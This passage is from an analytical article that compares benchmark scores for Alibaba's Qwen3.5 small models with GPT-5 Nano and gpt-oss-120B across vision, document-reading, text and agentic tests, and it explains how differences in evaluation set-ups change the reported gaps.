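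The gap is similar for GPT-5 mini, the next model up, which scores 74.1 on MMMU-Pro in OpenAI's results and 67.3 in Alibaba's. For the full-size GPT-5, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* uses OpenAI's own figure of 78.4. Alibaba's way of running MMMU-Pro therefore seems to give OpenAI's small models lower scores than OpenAI's does.

Using OpenAI's score of 62.6 for GPT-5 Nano instead of Alibaba's 57.2 cuts the 9B's lead from 12.9 points to 7.5. This is probably the fairer comparison, since each company had a strong incentive to get the best out of its own model. Using Artificial Analysis' score for the 9B would cut the lead further, to 6.6 points. The 9B is ahead in all three comparisons, but Alibaba's table alone makes the gap look nearly twice as large.

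Another of Alibaba's results suggests that its scoring sometimes marks correct answers from OpenAI's models as wrong. On ChartQA, which asks fairly simple questions about charts, the full-size GPT-5 scored 59.7 at high effort, while Alibaba's tiny Qwen3-VL-2B scored 86.6. On CharXiv's much harder reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored 57.8 even at minimal effort, while the 2B model scored 37.1. GPT-5 is unlikely to be so much worse than the 2B model at the easier questions, so the ChartQA scoring rule probably rejected correct answers because of how GPT-5 phrased them. GPT-5 Nano's ChartQA score of 52.1 is just as doubtful.

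### Video

Alibaba reports a score of 84.5 for Qwen3.5-9B on Video-MME with subtitles, and the figure quoted for GPT-5 Nano is 71.7. Part of this gap may come from how much of each video the models were given, since GPT-5 Nano gets only still frames.

In its November tests, Alibaba gave its own models two frames per second, up to 2,048 per video. It gave GPT-5 at most 256 frames per video and acknowledged that the comparison might not be completely fair. It didn't list a limit for GPT-5 Nano, but the 256-frame limit probably applied there too, since both models run on the same service.

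A two-minute clip sampled at two frames per second has only 240 frames, so the limit makes no difference. For an hour-long video, 2,048 frames works out to one every 1.8 seconds, and 256 to one every 14 seconds. Someone could walk into a room, pick something up and leave between two of GPT-5 Nano's frames. Some Video-MME videos are that long, so the limit probably lowered GPT-5 Nano's score.

Still, the 71.7 doesn't look too low. OpenAI measured 65.7% for GPT-5 Nano on the long videos in Video-MME, also with subtitles, and long videos should be harder than the full set. OpenAI also used at most 256 frames in its VideoMMMU test, so Alibaba's limit wasn't unusual. Customers have to choose frames for GPT-5 Nano too. The 9B's capacity for more frames is an advantage for someone searching long recordings, but it is little evidence of which model understands a given frame better.

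In Alibaba's tests, GPT-5 Nano scored 66.2 without subtitles, 5.5 points lower than with them. A model can answer some of the questions by reading the dialogue, so a score with subtitles partly measures reading.

### Documents

The press reports list a score of 87.7 for the 9B on OmniDocBench v1.5 and no score for GPT-5 Nano. Alibaba tested GPT-5 Nano on OmniDocBench in November, but it reported edit distance, which measures how much correction a transcription needs. That result can't be converted into a v1.5 score.

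Nanonets, which sells document-reading software, tested both models on OmniDocBench version 1.5. Its *OmniDocBench* page lists the 9B at 76.7 and GPT-5 Nano at 63.4, a lead of 13.3 points. Nanonets' own models rank second and third there, but the company has no obvious reason to favour either Alibaba or OpenAI.

The overall score is the average of three parts:

Overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

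The text edit distance is 0 for a perfect transcription and 1 for a completely wrong one. The formula score measures how closely each formula's characters and layout match the correct version, and the table score does the same for each table's structure and cell contents.

| Part | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Text, as 100 × (1 − edit distance) | 74.7 | 68.1 |
| Formulas | 81.4 | 61.0 |
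| Tables | 73.9 | 61.2 |
| Overall | 76.7 | 63.4 |

The 9B is ahead on all three parts, with its largest lead on formulas. But Nanonets ranks it 17th of 29, behind GPT-5 mini at 82.5 and Ministral-8B, an open model of similar size from the French company Mistral, at 78.3. VentureBeat wrote that the 9B "leads the pack" on this test, which is true only among the models Alibaba chose.

### Why Nanonets' score is 11 points lower than Alibaba's

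Nanonets lists the 9B at 76.7, far below Alibaba's 87.7. The scoring formula probably isn't the reason, because another Qwen model shows a similar drop under the same formula. *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026), a paper on a document-reading model, uses the formula above and lists Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger Alibaba model, at 89.15, while Nanonets lists it at 81.9.

| Part, for Qwen3-VL-235B | *LingDT-VL-OCR* | Nanonets | Drop |
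|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as 100 × (1 − edit distance) | 93.1 | 83.8 | 9.3 |
| Formulas | 88.1 | 75.1 | 13.0 |
| Tables | 86.2 | 86.8 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 89.15 | 81.9 | 7.25 |

The whole drop is in text and formulas. That fits a difference in output format better than Nanonets sending the model blurred or shrunken pages, which should have lowered the table score too. A scoring program finds formulas by the markers around them. If a model uses markers that the program doesn't recognise, the formula counts as missing and its characters count as errors in the surrounding text. The text and formula scores both fall, while the table score stays the same. The instructions given to the model can cause or prevent this, and Alibaba knows which instructions suit its own models.

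If the 9B lost about as much as the larger model, the set-up explains roughly 7 of the 11 points. The other 4 could come from the reasoning setting or the output limit, but Nanonets lists neither beside the score. A small model that reasons at length may reach that limit before it has transcribed a full page.

The 9B's results on documents are therefore likely to depend heavily on the instructions. Nanonets' figures are better for comparing it with GPT-5 Nano because the same tester ran both models. The 13.3-point lead is close to the 9B's leads in Alibaba's other visual results.

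### Other document tests

Nanonets also ran both models on two other benchmarks. OlmOCR Bench covers difficult pages, such as old scans and dense mathematics. Nanonets' IDP Core Bench has four kinds of task, using about 2,000 invoices, receipts, forms and handwritten documents.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| OlmOCR Bench, overall | 77.2 | 35.2 |
| OlmOCR Bench, mathematics papers | 86.0 | 2.5 |
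| OlmOCR Bench, long or tiny text | 84.8 | 5.0 |
| OlmOCR Bench, tables | 86.3 | 55.2 |
| IDP Core Bench, overall | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| IDP Core Bench, extracting fields | 86.5 | 84.7 |
| IDP Core Bench, reading printed and handwritten text | 65.5 | **69.6** |
| IDP Core Bench, tables | 76.6 | 45.3 |
| IDP Core Bench, questions about a document | 79.5 | 63.5 |

The 42-point gap on OlmOCR Bench probably overstates the difference between the models. Nanonets lists GPT-5 Nano at 2.5 on mathematics papers, but it scored 61.0 on the formulas in OmniDocBench, so a format mismatch is again the likely cause of the low score. Its 5.0 on long or tiny text may be a real weakness, if the page images reached the model at too low a resolution to read.

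GPT-5 Nano wins one part, reading printed and handwritten text, by 4.1 points. The two models are nearly level on extracting fields, such as the date and total on an invoice. Qwen3.5-9B scores 31 points higher on tables and 16 points higher on questions about what a document contains, according to Nanonets.

Other testers have measured the 9B but not GPT-5 Nano under the same conditions. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a harder document test that includes damaged and real-world pages. In one set of its results, the 9B scores 65.5, about level with Qwen3.5-27B (65.9) and ahead of Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter flagship (62.7) and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol (61.6). Model size evidently matters little in this kind of work, which makes the 9B's good document scores easier to believe. Its 65.5 also suggests that accuracy on messy pages will be lower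 than its 87.7 on OmniDocBench.

The 9B ranks tenth on *OCRBench v2*, a test of reading text in images, with 58.7, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.3. In Alibaba's November tests, GPT-5 Nano scored 48.1 on the English part of the test and 33.6 on the Chinese part. The set-ups differ, but GPT-5 Nano would probably rank well below the 9B.

Qwen3.5-9B did less well in tests by Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools. *GPT-5.4 Nano vs Qwen3.5 9b* gives it an average of 56.0% over four practical vision tasks, which placed it 51st of 72 models in November 2026. Roboflow has run GPT-5 Nano only on an older version of its tests, where the model passed 13 of 15 questions about product defects and none of the 10 that required counting objects.

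### Did GPT-5 Nano win any of Alibaba's visual tests?

The Batch reports that Qwen3.5-9B beat GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on "most" of the vision benchmarks, which implies that at least one of the two beat it on at least one benchmark. The article doesn't name the exceptions.

In November, GPT-5 Nano at high effort beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on a few tests. It led 75.8 to 74.1 on MMMU, 78.0 to 73.2 on DynaMath, which varies the figures and numbers in mathematics problems, and 63.1 to 62.0 on MMVU, a set of specialist questions about videos. Qwen3.5-9B may have overtaken GPT-5 Nano on all three, since it scored between 4 and 16 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro, MathVista and MathVision. GPT-5 Nano's clearest win is still in Nanonets' test of printed and handwritten text.

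### Does the lead extend to text?

Some accounts of the release shorten The Batch's finding to "beats GPT-5 Nano on most benchmarks". The original statement was about vision only, so a comparison on text has to rely on OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5 Nano. Only two tests appear both in OpenAI's list and in the press reports on the 9B:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano, high effort | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
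| GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 90.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B scores higher on both tests, by about 21 of the 198 science questions and about two of the 30 mathematics problems. OpenAI's list calls the mathematics contest only "HMMT 2025", but the list came out in August, so it must refer to the February contest.

gpt-oss-120B scores 8.9 points higher than GPT-5 Nano on GPQA Diamond and 14.4 points higher on HMMT, so beating GPT-5 Nano in science or mathematics is less of an achievement than beating gpt-oss-120B.

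There is no evidence for or against the claim on programming and tool use. OpenAI lists GPT-5 Nano at 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and at 48.4% on Aider polyglot, which tests code editing. On τ2-bench, where a model uses tools to handle simulated customer-service cases, it scored 41.0% on airline cases, 62.3% on retail and 35.5% on telecom. VentureBeat and The Batch give no score for the 9B on any of these tests.

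GPT-5 Nano may also be the stronger of the two OpenAI models in long conversations. On MultiChallenge, OpenAI reports 54.9% for GPT-5 Nano, and Alibaba reports 45.3% for gpt-oss-120B. The scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI replaced the test's usual grading model, which often marked answers wrongly, with a more accurate one.

The result is less relevant to new customers than it was in March, because OpenAI now recommends a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for most new work where speed and cost matter.

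## How did the 4B, 2B and 0.8B models score?

Qwen3.5-4B scores only a few points below the 9B on exams and visual tests, and still beats GPT-5 Nano on images. It falls far behind gpt-oss-120B on contest mathematics and programming. The 2B beats GPT-5 Nano on two of the visual tests for which Alibaba's scores are available, and the 0.8B beats it on none.

Most of the scores below come from logdew's *The Qwen3.5 Small Series Shock*, a blog post that quotes Alibaba's results. The 4B's HMMT and Video-MME scores come from VentureBeat, and the IFBench and LiveCodeBench scores come from the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which compares the 4B with a rival small model. A dash means these sources give no score.

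| Test | 4B | 2B | 0.8B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 76.2 | – | – | 80.1 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.1 | – | – | 80.8 | – |
| C-Eval | 85.1 | – | – | 76.2 | – |
| IFEval | 89.8 | – | – | 88.9 | – |
| IFBench | 59.2 | – | – | 69.0 | – |
| LongBench v2 | 50.0 | – | – | 48.2 | – |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 74.0 | – | – | 90.0 | 75.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.8 | – | – | 82.7 | – |
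| MMMU-Pro | 66.3 | – | – | Text only | 57.2 |
| MMMU | – | 64.2 | 49.0 | Text only | 75.8 |
| MathVision | 74.6 | – | – | Text only | 62.2 |
| MathVista | 85.1 | 76.7 | 62.2 | Text only | 71.5 |
| Video-MME, with subtitles | 83.5 | 75.6 | 63.8 | Text only | 71.7 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5 | 86.2 | – | – | Text only | 55.9 |

The 4B scores less than 5 points below the 9B on every visual test here, 3.4 below on MMLU-Pro, 5.5 below on GPQA Diamond and 9.2 below on HMMT. The gap on LiveCodeBench is similar to the one on HMMT, based on the 9B's score of 65.6 in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on another small model. The drop from the 27B to the 9B was also larger on contest mathematics than on exams.

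### The 4B against gpt-oss-120B

The 4B trails gpt-oss-120B by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 3.9 on GPQA Diamond (about eight of the 198 science questions), 16.0 on HMMT (about five of the 30 mathematics problems) and almost 27 on LiveCodeBench. It leads on C-Eval, IFEval and LongBench v2, but only the C-Eval lead is more than two points.

Other testers got much the same exam scores for the 4B. ITP's *First-step Evaluation Report* gives it 76.1 on GPQA Diamond and 79.4 on MMLU-Pro. LLMBase's *gpt-oss-120b (high) vs. Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* republishes Artificial Analysis' measurements of both models, and LLMBase's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* adds the 4B's scores with reasoning switched off:

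| Test | 4B, reasoning on | 4B, reasoning off | gpt-oss-120B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 77.1 | 71.2 | 78.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) | 7.8 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| SciCode (programming for scientific research) | 16.1 | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| IFBench | 52.0 | 33.3 | 69.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 55.7 | 28.3 | 50.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 18.2 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
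| τ²-bench | 92.1 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

The 4B and gpt-oss-120B score almost the same on GPQA Diamond, but they differ by five points or more on every other benchmark. gpt-oss-120B scores more than twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, while the 4B leads by 26 points on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test. A small model can evidently learn to follow a service procedure and call the right tools without knowing much science.

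The 4B also recalls few facts and rarely declines to answer when it doesn't have the right one. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. Artificial Analysis found that the 4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 80% of the rest. That is about 70 wrong answers per hundred questions, which gives a score of −57 (12.8 minus 70).

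### gpt-oss-20b and an older 80-billion-parameter model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is closer to the 4B in size, though still more than four times as large. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports, without giving figures, that the 4B beat it on most of Alibaba's language tests but not on reasoning and coding. The 4B leads by 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond, where gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5. The 9B's results against gpt-oss-120B follow the same pattern, so the weakness in reasoning and coding probably comes from how the two companies trained their models as well as from size.

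Paul Couvert called the 4B nearly on par with Alibaba's previous 80B-A3B model. He was right about exams. Zyphra, the company behind ZAYA1-8B, measured the older model at 76.7 on GPQA Diamond and 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, against 76.2 and 79.7 for the 4B in the same report. But on the February 2026 HMMT mathematics contest, the older model scored 79.3 and the 4B 63.6. The older model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B, so its advantage in mathematics probably comes from its larger total size or its training.

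logdew offers a reason why the small models do so well on exams: Alibaba trained them to imitate its larger Qwen3.5 models, a method called distillation. That would fit the scores, but The Batch lists Alibaba's training methods as undisclosed.

### The 4B against GPT-5 Nano

On image and video benchmarks, the 4B leads GPT-5 Nano by 9.1 points on MMMU-Pro, 12.4 on MathVision and 11.8 on Video-MME. The Batch reports that the 4B outscored both GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on most of the vision tests.

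The 4B's lead over GPT-5 Nano is least certain on MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis measured the 4B at 65.4, close to Alibaba's 66.3, but OpenAI reports 62.6 for GPT-5 Nano, not 57.2. With the Artificial Analysis and OpenAI scores, the lead shrinks to 2.8 points, or about 48 of the 1,730 questions. The doubt about frame limits that applies to the 9B's Video-MME lead also applies to the 4B's.

On text benchmarks, the 4B model scores five points higher than GPT-5 Nano on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 points lower on HMMT, a difference equal to half a problem.

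### What the 2B and 0.8B can be compared with

The Batch notes that the two smallest models "lack comparative metrics", meaning that Alibaba published their scores without any from rival companies. Three of the four visual scores that logdew quotes can still be compared with GPT-5 Nano's on the same tests. The 2B leads by 5.2 points on MathVista and 3.9 on Video-MME, and trails by 11.6 on MMMU. The 0.8B trails by 8 to 27 points on all three.

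MMMU's questions are university-level and require more knowledge than MathVista's, which may be why the 2B loses on MMMU. In Artificial Analysis' test, the 0.8B scored 25.8% on the harder MMMU-Pro. Random guessing would score a little over 10%, and GPT-5 Nano scored 36.5% even at minimal effort.

On OCRBench, the fourth visual test, the 2B scored 84.5 and the 0.8B scored 74.5. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5 Nano's scores on OCRBench v2, which is a different test. None of the four visual tests allows a comparison with gpt-oss-120B.

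Documents are the one area where a single tester has run all the small models and GPT-5 Nano. Nanonets' *Qwen3.5-4B* and its companion pages, *Qwen3.5-2B* and *Qwen3.5-0.8B*, give these overall scores:

| Test | 4B | 2B | 0.8B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.5 | 67.6 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| OlmOCR Bench | 75.4 | 71.9 | 64.8 | 35.2 |
| IDP Core Bench | 74.5 | 67.1 | 61.2 | 65.8 |

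The 4B leads GPT-5 Nano on all three, but its lead on OmniDocBench is only 4.2 points, compared with 30.3 in the figures logdew quotes. Nanonets scored the 4B 18.6 points lower than in those figures, and GPT-5 Nano 7.5 points higher. These differences are so large that the size of the 4B's lead depends more on the set-up than on the models.

The 2B's low OmniDocBench score is also suspect. Its text score is 37.9, below the 0.8B's 41.7, and Nanonets records far more reading-order errors for it than for the 4B. Yet the 2B does nearly as well as the 4B on OlmOCR Bench. It can apparently read a page but often fails to arrange the text as OmniDocBench requires.

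### Where text ability drops

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, gave the 4B 27 points in March 2026, the 2B 16 and the 0.8B 9, all with reasoning on. LLMBase lists gpt-oss-120B at 33.3 and the 4B at 27.1, so its figures appear to use the same version of the index. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) republish the firm's results for the two smallest models with reasoning off:

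| Model | Index, reasoning on | Index, reasoning off | GPQA Diamond, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 22.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16 | 14.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 | 9.9 | 23.6 |

The 2B scores 27 points lower than the 4B on GPQA Diamond, a far bigger drop than any between the 9B and the 4B. The 0.8B does no better than guessing, which would score 25%. Reasoning adds 4.5 points to the 4B's index score, but only about one to the 2B's and nothing to the 0.8B's, probably because the smaller models make mistakes too often to gain much from extra steps.

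The index may overstate the 0.8B model's ability. Design for Online lists a score of 65.2 for it on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, compared with 42.7 for the 2B. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better agent, so some of its points may come from a quirk in one test.

On easier tests, *MobileMoE* (2026), a study of models for phones, measured the 0.8B at 50.2% on the original MMLU, twice what guessing would score, and at 45.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The study measured the 2B at 38.8% on MMLU-Pro and 34.3% on GPQA Diamond. These scores shouldn't be compared with gpt-oss-120B's high-effort results, because the 2B's GPQA score is lower than even the one Artificial Analysis measured for it with reasoning off.

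All three models improved on Alibaba's previous generation, and the larger ones improved more. On the Artificial Analysis index, the 4B gained 9 points over its predecessor, the 2B about 3 and the 0.8B 2.5. In March, Artificial Analysis ranked the 4B first among models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. By July, Nanbeige4.2-3B had overtaken it, scoring 87.4 on GPQA Diamond in its developers' tests. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so the March scores can't be compared with current ones, such as the 2B's score of 7.

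### Does the 4B get only 45% on GPQA Diamond?

36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, quoted a developer who put the 4B at about 45% on GPQA Diamond and 15% on HMMT. Both figures are far below Alibaba's 76.2 and 74.0. The outside results on GPQA Diamond range from 76.1 to 78.2, which supports Alibaba's score. On the February 2026 HMMT contest, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* lists the 4B at 60.6 and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* lists it at 63.6. Both scores are about four times the developer's figure.

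Switching reasoning off could account for most of the gap on HMMT. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), the older Qwen3-4B scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME contest with reasoning on and 20.7% with it off. If Qwen3.5-4B lost the same share of its HMMT score, it would get about 25%.

GPQA Diamond is harder to explain, because the 4B still scored 71.2% there with reasoning off. But a model in that mode can still work through a problem in its visible answer, unless the tester asks for only the letter. The older Qwen3-4B wrote about 1,500 tokens per GPQA question with reasoning off. The test in *General Decision Models* (2026) may have allowed only the letter. The 4B scored 71.5% on 200 MMLU-Pro questions there with reasoning on and 38.0% with it off, when it answered about 18 times faster. The same 33.5-point drop on GPQA would leave it at about 43%.

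Reasoning mode alone doesn't account for the claim. Either the test also kept the model from writing out its working in the answer, or the developer may have had another model's scores. Qwen3.5-2B gets 43.8% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning off, and the older Qwen3-4B gets 42.8%. The older 4B fits both claims best, since its 20.7% on AIME would probably mean a somewhat lower score on HMMT, which is harder for small models.

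## Do independent tests give the same result?

Independent results on text benchmarks largely match Alibaba's. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5-9B at 32 on its Intelligence Index, with reasoning on. On the same version of the index, gpt-oss-120B scored 33 and GPT-5 Nano 27, both at high effort. Although the 9B and gpt-oss-120B nearly tie overall, the 9B is much better at handling customer-service cases with tools and much worse at scientific programming.

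The 9B's score of 32 was about twice that of the best models under 10 billion parameters from other companies, Falcon-H1R-7B (16) and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 (15). Alibaba's previous-generation Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17.

### How Artificial Analysis runs its tests

Artificial Analysis uses the same prompts and scoring rules for every model, whereas Alibaba's table seems to mix its own runs with other people's. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the models get plain instructions and no worked examples. Reasoning models run at a temperature of 0.6 unless their developer recommends another value. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) Reasoning models can write as many tokens as their developer allows, so one that reasons at length, like the 9B, has room to finish.

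On GPQA Diamond, the prompt asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A", and a program searches for that line. If the program doesn't find one, it tries eight other patterns, including a boxed letter and a lone letter at the end. It takes the last match, in case the model corrected itself. The program should therefore rarely miss a right answer because of its format, a problem that probably did affect some of the document tests.

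Another language model grades open-ended responses by comparing them with the official answers. Until August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded Humanity's Last Exam, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B graded AA-LCR, the long-document test. Grading against an official answer leaves little scope for bias towards models from the same developer.

In March, the firm was using version 4.0 of the index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, in The Batch, describes this version as an average of ten benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability.

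### Scores on the same version

Artificial Analysis has since moved to newer versions, but other sites have republished its version 4.0 results. The 9B's scores below come from Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026), which drops some decimal points, listing GPQA as "806%". The high-effort scores for the OpenAI models come from Design for Online's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* and *OpenAI: GPT-5 Nano*. LLMBase lists gpt-oss-120B's low-effort scores.

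| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | gpt-oss-120B, high effort | gpt-oss-120B, low effort | GPT-5 Nano, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.0 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 24.5 | 26.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.6 | 78.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 59.0 | 50.7 | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| IFBench | 66.7 | 69.0 | 58.3 | 67.6 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 86.8 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 36.5 |
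| Terminal-Bench Hard | 24.2 | 23.5 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 27.5 | 38.9 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.3 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 8.2 |

The 9B scores higher than gpt-oss-120B at high effort on four of these seven tests, and higher than GPT-5 Nano on five. When gpt-oss-120B is run at low effort to save time, it beats the 9B only on SciCode.

GPT-5 Nano loses little at medium effort, with an index score of 25.9 in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (medium)*. At minimal effort, its score falls to 13.8 in Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (minimal)*.

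Design for Online's *Qwen: Qwen3.5-9B* lists a second set of scores for the 9B, apparently with reasoning off: 27.3 on the index, 78.6 on GPQA Diamond and 8.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing that 27.3 with gpt-oss-120B's 33.3 would suggest that the 9B is six points behind, but the gap is 0.9 when both models use reasoning.

### Which of Alibaba's results hold up?

Artificial Analysis also found that Qwen3.5-9B leads both models on GPQA Diamond, though it measured slightly lower scores for all three than their developers did. It scored the 9B at 80.6 rather than 81.7, gpt-oss-120B at 78.2 rather than the 80.1 that OpenAI reports, and GPT-5 Nano at 67.6 rather than 71.2. The 9B's lead over gpt-oss-120B is 2.4 points, or about five of the 198 questions, compared with 1.6 points in Alibaba's results. Its lead over GPT-5 Nano is 13 points, compared with 10.5.

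Vals AI, another testing firm, measured GPT-5 Nano at 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. This low score is hard to explain, because the firm's MMLU-Pro score for the same model, 77.9%, is close to the 77.2% that Artificial Analysis measured at medium effort. Alibaba's MMLU-Pro score for Qwen3.5-9B is 82.5%, about five points higher than either GPT-5 Nano score.

Independent testing also supports the long-document result. AA-LCR has 100 questions, each with about 100,000 tokens of company reports, legal texts and similar material. The 9B answered about eight more questions correctly than gpt-oss-120B. Documents of that length fit within gpt-oss-120B's 131,000-token limit, so truncation doesn't explain its lower score.

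In Artificial Analysis's IFBench results, gpt-oss-120B leads Qwen3.5-9B by 2.3 points (about seven of the 294 requests), compared with the 4.5 points that the circulating figures imply. GPT-5 Nano is also slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-9B. The 9B may score a little higher here than in the circulating figures because Artificial Analysis uses IFBench's lenient scoring, which also checks the response with its first line, last line or asterisks removed.

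Alibaba's gpt-oss-120B scores on IFBench and AA-LCR are the same as these, so only the 9B's scores on those two tests are new evidence.

Version 4.0 of the index left several of Alibaba's claims untested because it had no contest mathematics, Chinese exams or questions in other languages. Artificial Analysis had also removed MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, two months before the 9B came out. The 12-point lead on C-Eval and the 3-point lead on MMMLU still depend on Alibaba's figures.

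### Customer service, terminals and code

The 9B's largest lead is on τ²-Bench Telecom. In each of the benchmark's 114 cases, the model acts as a support agent for a phone company while a second model plays the customer. Both can take actions, such as changing a setting on the customer's phone. The agent succeeds if the fault is gone at the end, whatever it said. The 9B leads gpt-oss-120B by 21 points, or about 24 cases, and GPT-5 Nano by more than 57 cases.

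Artificial Analysis used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B to play the customer, which might have made the conversations easier for another Qwen model. That choice doesn't seem to have hurt GPT-5 Nano, which scored 36.5, one point above the 35.5 OpenAI measured on the telecom cases. The test is a poor guide to general ability, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.1 on it, five points more than the 9B, even though the smaller model scores lower on nearly everything else.

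Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 command-line tasks, and each model tries every task three times. The 9B and gpt-oss-120B scored 24.2 and 23.5, or 32 and 31 successes in 132 attempts. GPT-5 Nano succeeded 16 times at high effort but 23 times at medium, which suggests that luck plays a large part.

The 9B loses most clearly on SciCode, which divides a scientific computing problem into steps and has the model write a Python function for each one. Artificial Analysis includes background notes by scientists in the prompt, so the 9B's difficulty is more likely to be with the programming than with the science. It scores 27.5, below even GPT-5 Nano at minimal effort (29.1). Scores rise steeply with size among the Qwen3.5 models, from 16.1 for the 4B to 39.5 for the 27B, the smallest to match gpt-oss-120B.

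These results agree with The Batch's report that the 9B trailed gpt-oss-120B on coding, and they show it trailing GPT-5 Nano as well. GPT-5 Nano also has the higher reported score on LiveCodeBench. Artificial Analysis measured it at 76.3% at medium effort, while the Nanbeige report lists the 9B at 65.6.

Programming also accounts for most of the 9B's 0.9-point deficit against gpt-oss-120B on the overall index. On Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Index, gpt-oss-120B scores 28.6 and the 9B scores 25.3. Those scores are consistent with an average that gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode. Coding made up a quarter of version 4.0 of the overall index, so the 3.3-point difference accounts for about 0.8 points of the deficit. The 9B's gains and losses in the other three categories nearly cancel out.

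### Factual recall

The 9B is weak at recalling facts and seldom declines to answer when it can't recall one. It scored −56 on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It answered 14.7% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 82%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 82% of the rest instead of declining. All three models discussed here scored below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question.

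Artificial Analysis scores gpt-oss-120B at −49 (*GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*) and GPT-5 Nano at −29 (*GPT-5 nano (high) vs. GLM-4.5 (Reasoning)*). Both scores are from later in 2026, after the firm changed the model that judges the answers. When it announced the change in August, it reported slightly higher scores across the updated tests. The new judge may account for some of gpt-oss-120B's 7-point lead over Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5 Nano's 27-point lead is too large to be explained by a slight increase.

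GPT-5 Nano's score of −29 doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge than the 9B has. A model with the same knowledge as the 9B could also score −29 by refusing more often, for example with 15 right answers, 44 wrong ones and 41 refusals. Those refusals would still help a user who can't check the answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) links weak recall to small size, and Alibaba's models fit that pattern. The 4B scores −57, the 9B −56, the 27B −42 and the 397B flagship −30. gpt-oss-120B fits the pattern less well, scoring lower than the 27B despite having more than four times as many parameters. Its low score is consistent with its poor result on SuperGPQA, the broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

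The 9B did worse on factual recall than on exams, but it did well on AA-LCR, where the answers are in the documents. It is therefore better suited to questions about a text the user supplies than to questions it must answer from memory.

### Tests by other researchers

Few academic papers test the 9B beside either OpenAI model. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models, including the 9B and gpt-oss-120B, on 3,076 medical questions, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0 for every model. All fourteen scored above 60% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and gpt-oss-120B ranked in the middle overall.

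The study also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, using Qwen3.5-9B as Alibaba's smaller model. The smaller models scored 8.7 points lower on average than the larger ones, and only two of the six reached the level of human experts on the licensing questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of the evidence that Qwen3.5-9B matches gpt-oss-120B comes from multiple-choice exams such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but users rarely include answer options with their questions.

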